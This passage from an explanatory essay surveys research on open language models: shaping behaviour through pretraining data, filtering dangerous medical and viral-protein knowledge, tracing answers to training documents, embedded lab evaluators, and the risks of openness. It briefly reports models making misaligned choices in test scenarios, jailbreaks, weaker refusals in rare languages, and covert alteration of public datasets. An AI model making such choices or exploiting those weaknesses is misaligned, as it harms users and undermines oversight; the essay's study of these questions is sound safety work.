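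Minder and colleagues put the desired behaviour into pretraining more directly. They took documents from the corpus behind Olmo 3 and had a model write short first-person comments judging about 10% of them against a list of principles. The comments made up only 0.55% of the training text. Their 3-billion-parameter models made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the comments were spread throughout pretraining, but not when the same comments were added only near the end. Adding the comments late worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards).

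Tice and colleagues found less benefit from starting early. Their post-trained models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when good examples appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when the examples were added in a final billion tokens. The two teams used different text and different tests, so the results don't strictly conflict. Both teams released their models, so another group could settle part of the question without new pretraining by testing each team's models on the other's scenarios.

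O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model may need to recognize in order to avoid. The scenario results fit this, since adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

If a chatbot tells a beekeeper to open the hives every day in January, a researcher can search for the source of that advice when the training corpus is open. The Allen Institute for AI's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. A match means only that the model could have learned the advice there, and a search for exact wording misses paraphrases.

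Influence functions estimate the effect of a document without requiring the same words. For a training document *z* and an answer *a*, the estimate is roughly

$$I(z,a)=\nabla_\theta\log p(a)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p(z),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a text and *H* describes how sharply the training error curves around the final parameters. The estimate is large when the parameter changes that make the document more likely also make the answer more likely. A real model has billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate *H*. Rathi and Radford cite work by Grosse and colleagues in which influence varied a lot between tokens in the same document, one of their reasons for filtering tokens.

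Removing text and retraining the model gives firmer evidence. Minder and colleagues withheld every post-training example that cited a particular principle. Their model still cited it, at 21% of the normal rate on average, while a model trained without the pretraining comments never did, so the citations must have come from pretraining. This method works for a category of text, but at $40,000 for a new run, it is too expensive for testing a single page, such as one on beekeeping.

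### From small models to the frontier

All these models are tiny by frontier-lab standards. The next table approximates training compute as six operations per parameter per token, and uses Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

| Study | Largest model | Training tokens | GPT-5's compute, relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.0 billion parameters | 21 billion | 520,000 times |
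| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | about 36 billion | 170,000 times |
| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | 500 billion | 7,300 times |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2,900 times |

The trends with model size are somewhat encouraging. Filtering weakened the unwanted ability more in larger models, both for medicine and for viral proteins. In the work by Minder and colleagues, the advantage of early comments over late ones on the moral dilemmas grew from 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 in the larger one. But a university that could afford only the smaller model might have concluded that timing hardly mattered.

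Other findings may reverse with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough compute, training without a quality filter can work better than training with one. The paper studies filtering for general quality rather than dangerous knowledge, but it shows that a conclusion about data drawn from small training runs can fail in large ones. A frontier model might also infer removed facts from the data that remains. None of the language-model studies above included the large-scale reinforcement learning that labs now use, which could weaken behaviors learned in pretraining.

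Most of these experiments still work with an old corpus. O'Brien et al. and Tice et al. both used text from DataComp-LM, whose web crawls end in 2022. Their comparisons are fair because every version started from the same source. A team could repeat *Deep Ignorance* on the same files in 2030.

The age of the data matters more for research on what people write about AI. The 45% rate for ordinary web text mostly reflects writing from before ChatGPT. Since then, people have published far more about real AI systems, and chatbots have generated many pages in their own style. A model trained on the web of 2026 would quite possibly start at a different rate. Testing this requires recent crawls, which are the most affected by sites blocking crawlers and by machine-written pages.

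Restrictions on web data could also make filtering harder to study. Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests when trained on ordinary FineWeb. If a future corpus lacks the medical sites that block crawlers, the unfiltered model will do worse on these tests, and filtering will have a smaller measurable effect. Researchers could add open-access papers, though these are a poor replacement for pages written for patients.

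### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs can let selected outsiders study models that the public can't use. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Researchers using a fully open model |
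|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Weights, data, code and recipe |
| Power to stop publication | No veto | Assessors publish independently | None |
| Other control by the developer | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential material, requests for delay | None |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

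An evaluator given access "similar to an employee's" or within "an agreed scope" may still be unable to search the pretraining corpus. A company may keep sensitive data from many of its own staff, and copyright suits give it a strong reason to restrict access to the corpus. Without the corpus, an evaluator can test a frontier model's behaviour and perhaps examine its internal workings, but can't trace an answer to its source or check what a biology filter removed.

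Even with full access to the data, outside researchers couldn't afford to run a version of *Deep Ignorance* at frontier scale. At the price per operation implied by Tice and colleagues' runs, training another GPT-5 would cost about $116 million. Training two 6.9-billion-parameter models on a lab's own corpus, one with the filter and one without, would cost about $80,000. A lab could easily afford that, and outsiders would learn something about its data from the result without the lab releasing any of it.

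Embedded evaluators have a large advantage over everyone else because they can examine the models that matter most, possibly before release. But six people can pursue only a limited number of questions, and readers can't repeat their work. Zingg and colleagues similarly argue that showing a model to selected auditors under a confidentiality agreement brings some of the benefits of openness, but that fewer people check the results.

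### What full openness gives away

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich question the common belief that open models, like open-source software, are safer because many people can inspect and fix them. They give several reasons why the comparison fails.

- Nobody can easily confirm that published weights came from the published data. Training the same model twice gives different weights, and methods for proving how a developer trained a model have worked only for small ones.
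- A developer can't recall a released model. If somebody finds a way to misuse it, a corrected version doesn't help, because the attacker can keep the old one.
- Published data can guide an attack. It shows, for example, which languages are rare in the training text, and models are often worse at refusing harmful requests in those languages.

The first objection is right about trust in a developer, but it is weak against the studies above. In those studies, researchers trained the models themselves and compared them with one another, so they didn't need to verify anyone else's weights. A researcher can also restart from a published checkpoint and see whether training continues roughly as described. Zingg and colleagues accept this as a partial check.

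The second is more serious, though it concerns weights much more than data. Zingg and colleagues also acknowledge that much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models, including closed ones, came from work on open weights. Attackers benefit from open weights too, since some attacks developed on an open model work on others.

EleutherAI is more favourable to openness. It argues that developers should design safeguards for open models from the start, beginning with the pretraining data, instead of borrowing methods that work only behind a company's interface. Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, has since sounded more uneasy. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he still expects open weights to help outside safety researchers, who could study the models and also use them for AI labour if access to commercial models becomes scarce. But he also wants to use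 his own work as a case study in how well-meant safety research can avoid doing more harm than good.

If contaminated and restricted web data slows fully open projects, it might reduce misuse a little, because the recipes and corpora these projects publish help anyone who wants to build a model, including people with bad intentions. The reduction is probably small for now. Companies such as Moonshot already release the weights of more capable models, only months behind the frontier, and people can misuse those models without the training data. Outside researchers need training data for their work, so slowing the fully open projects hinders scrutiny more than it reduces misuse, unless those projects catch up with the open-weight companies or the companies stop releasing weights.

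*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that a filter built to remove dangerous biology could instead remove text about a historical event or a political view. Someone who altered a popular public dataset could influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Publishing both the filter and the unfiltered text makes such a change much easier to find.

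Developers can also withhold only the most sensitive part of their work. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, code and filtered training data, but not the documents their filter had removed. Others could still recover those documents, since the original corpus and the filtering code are both public. Researchers can repeat the main comparison without the withheld collection.
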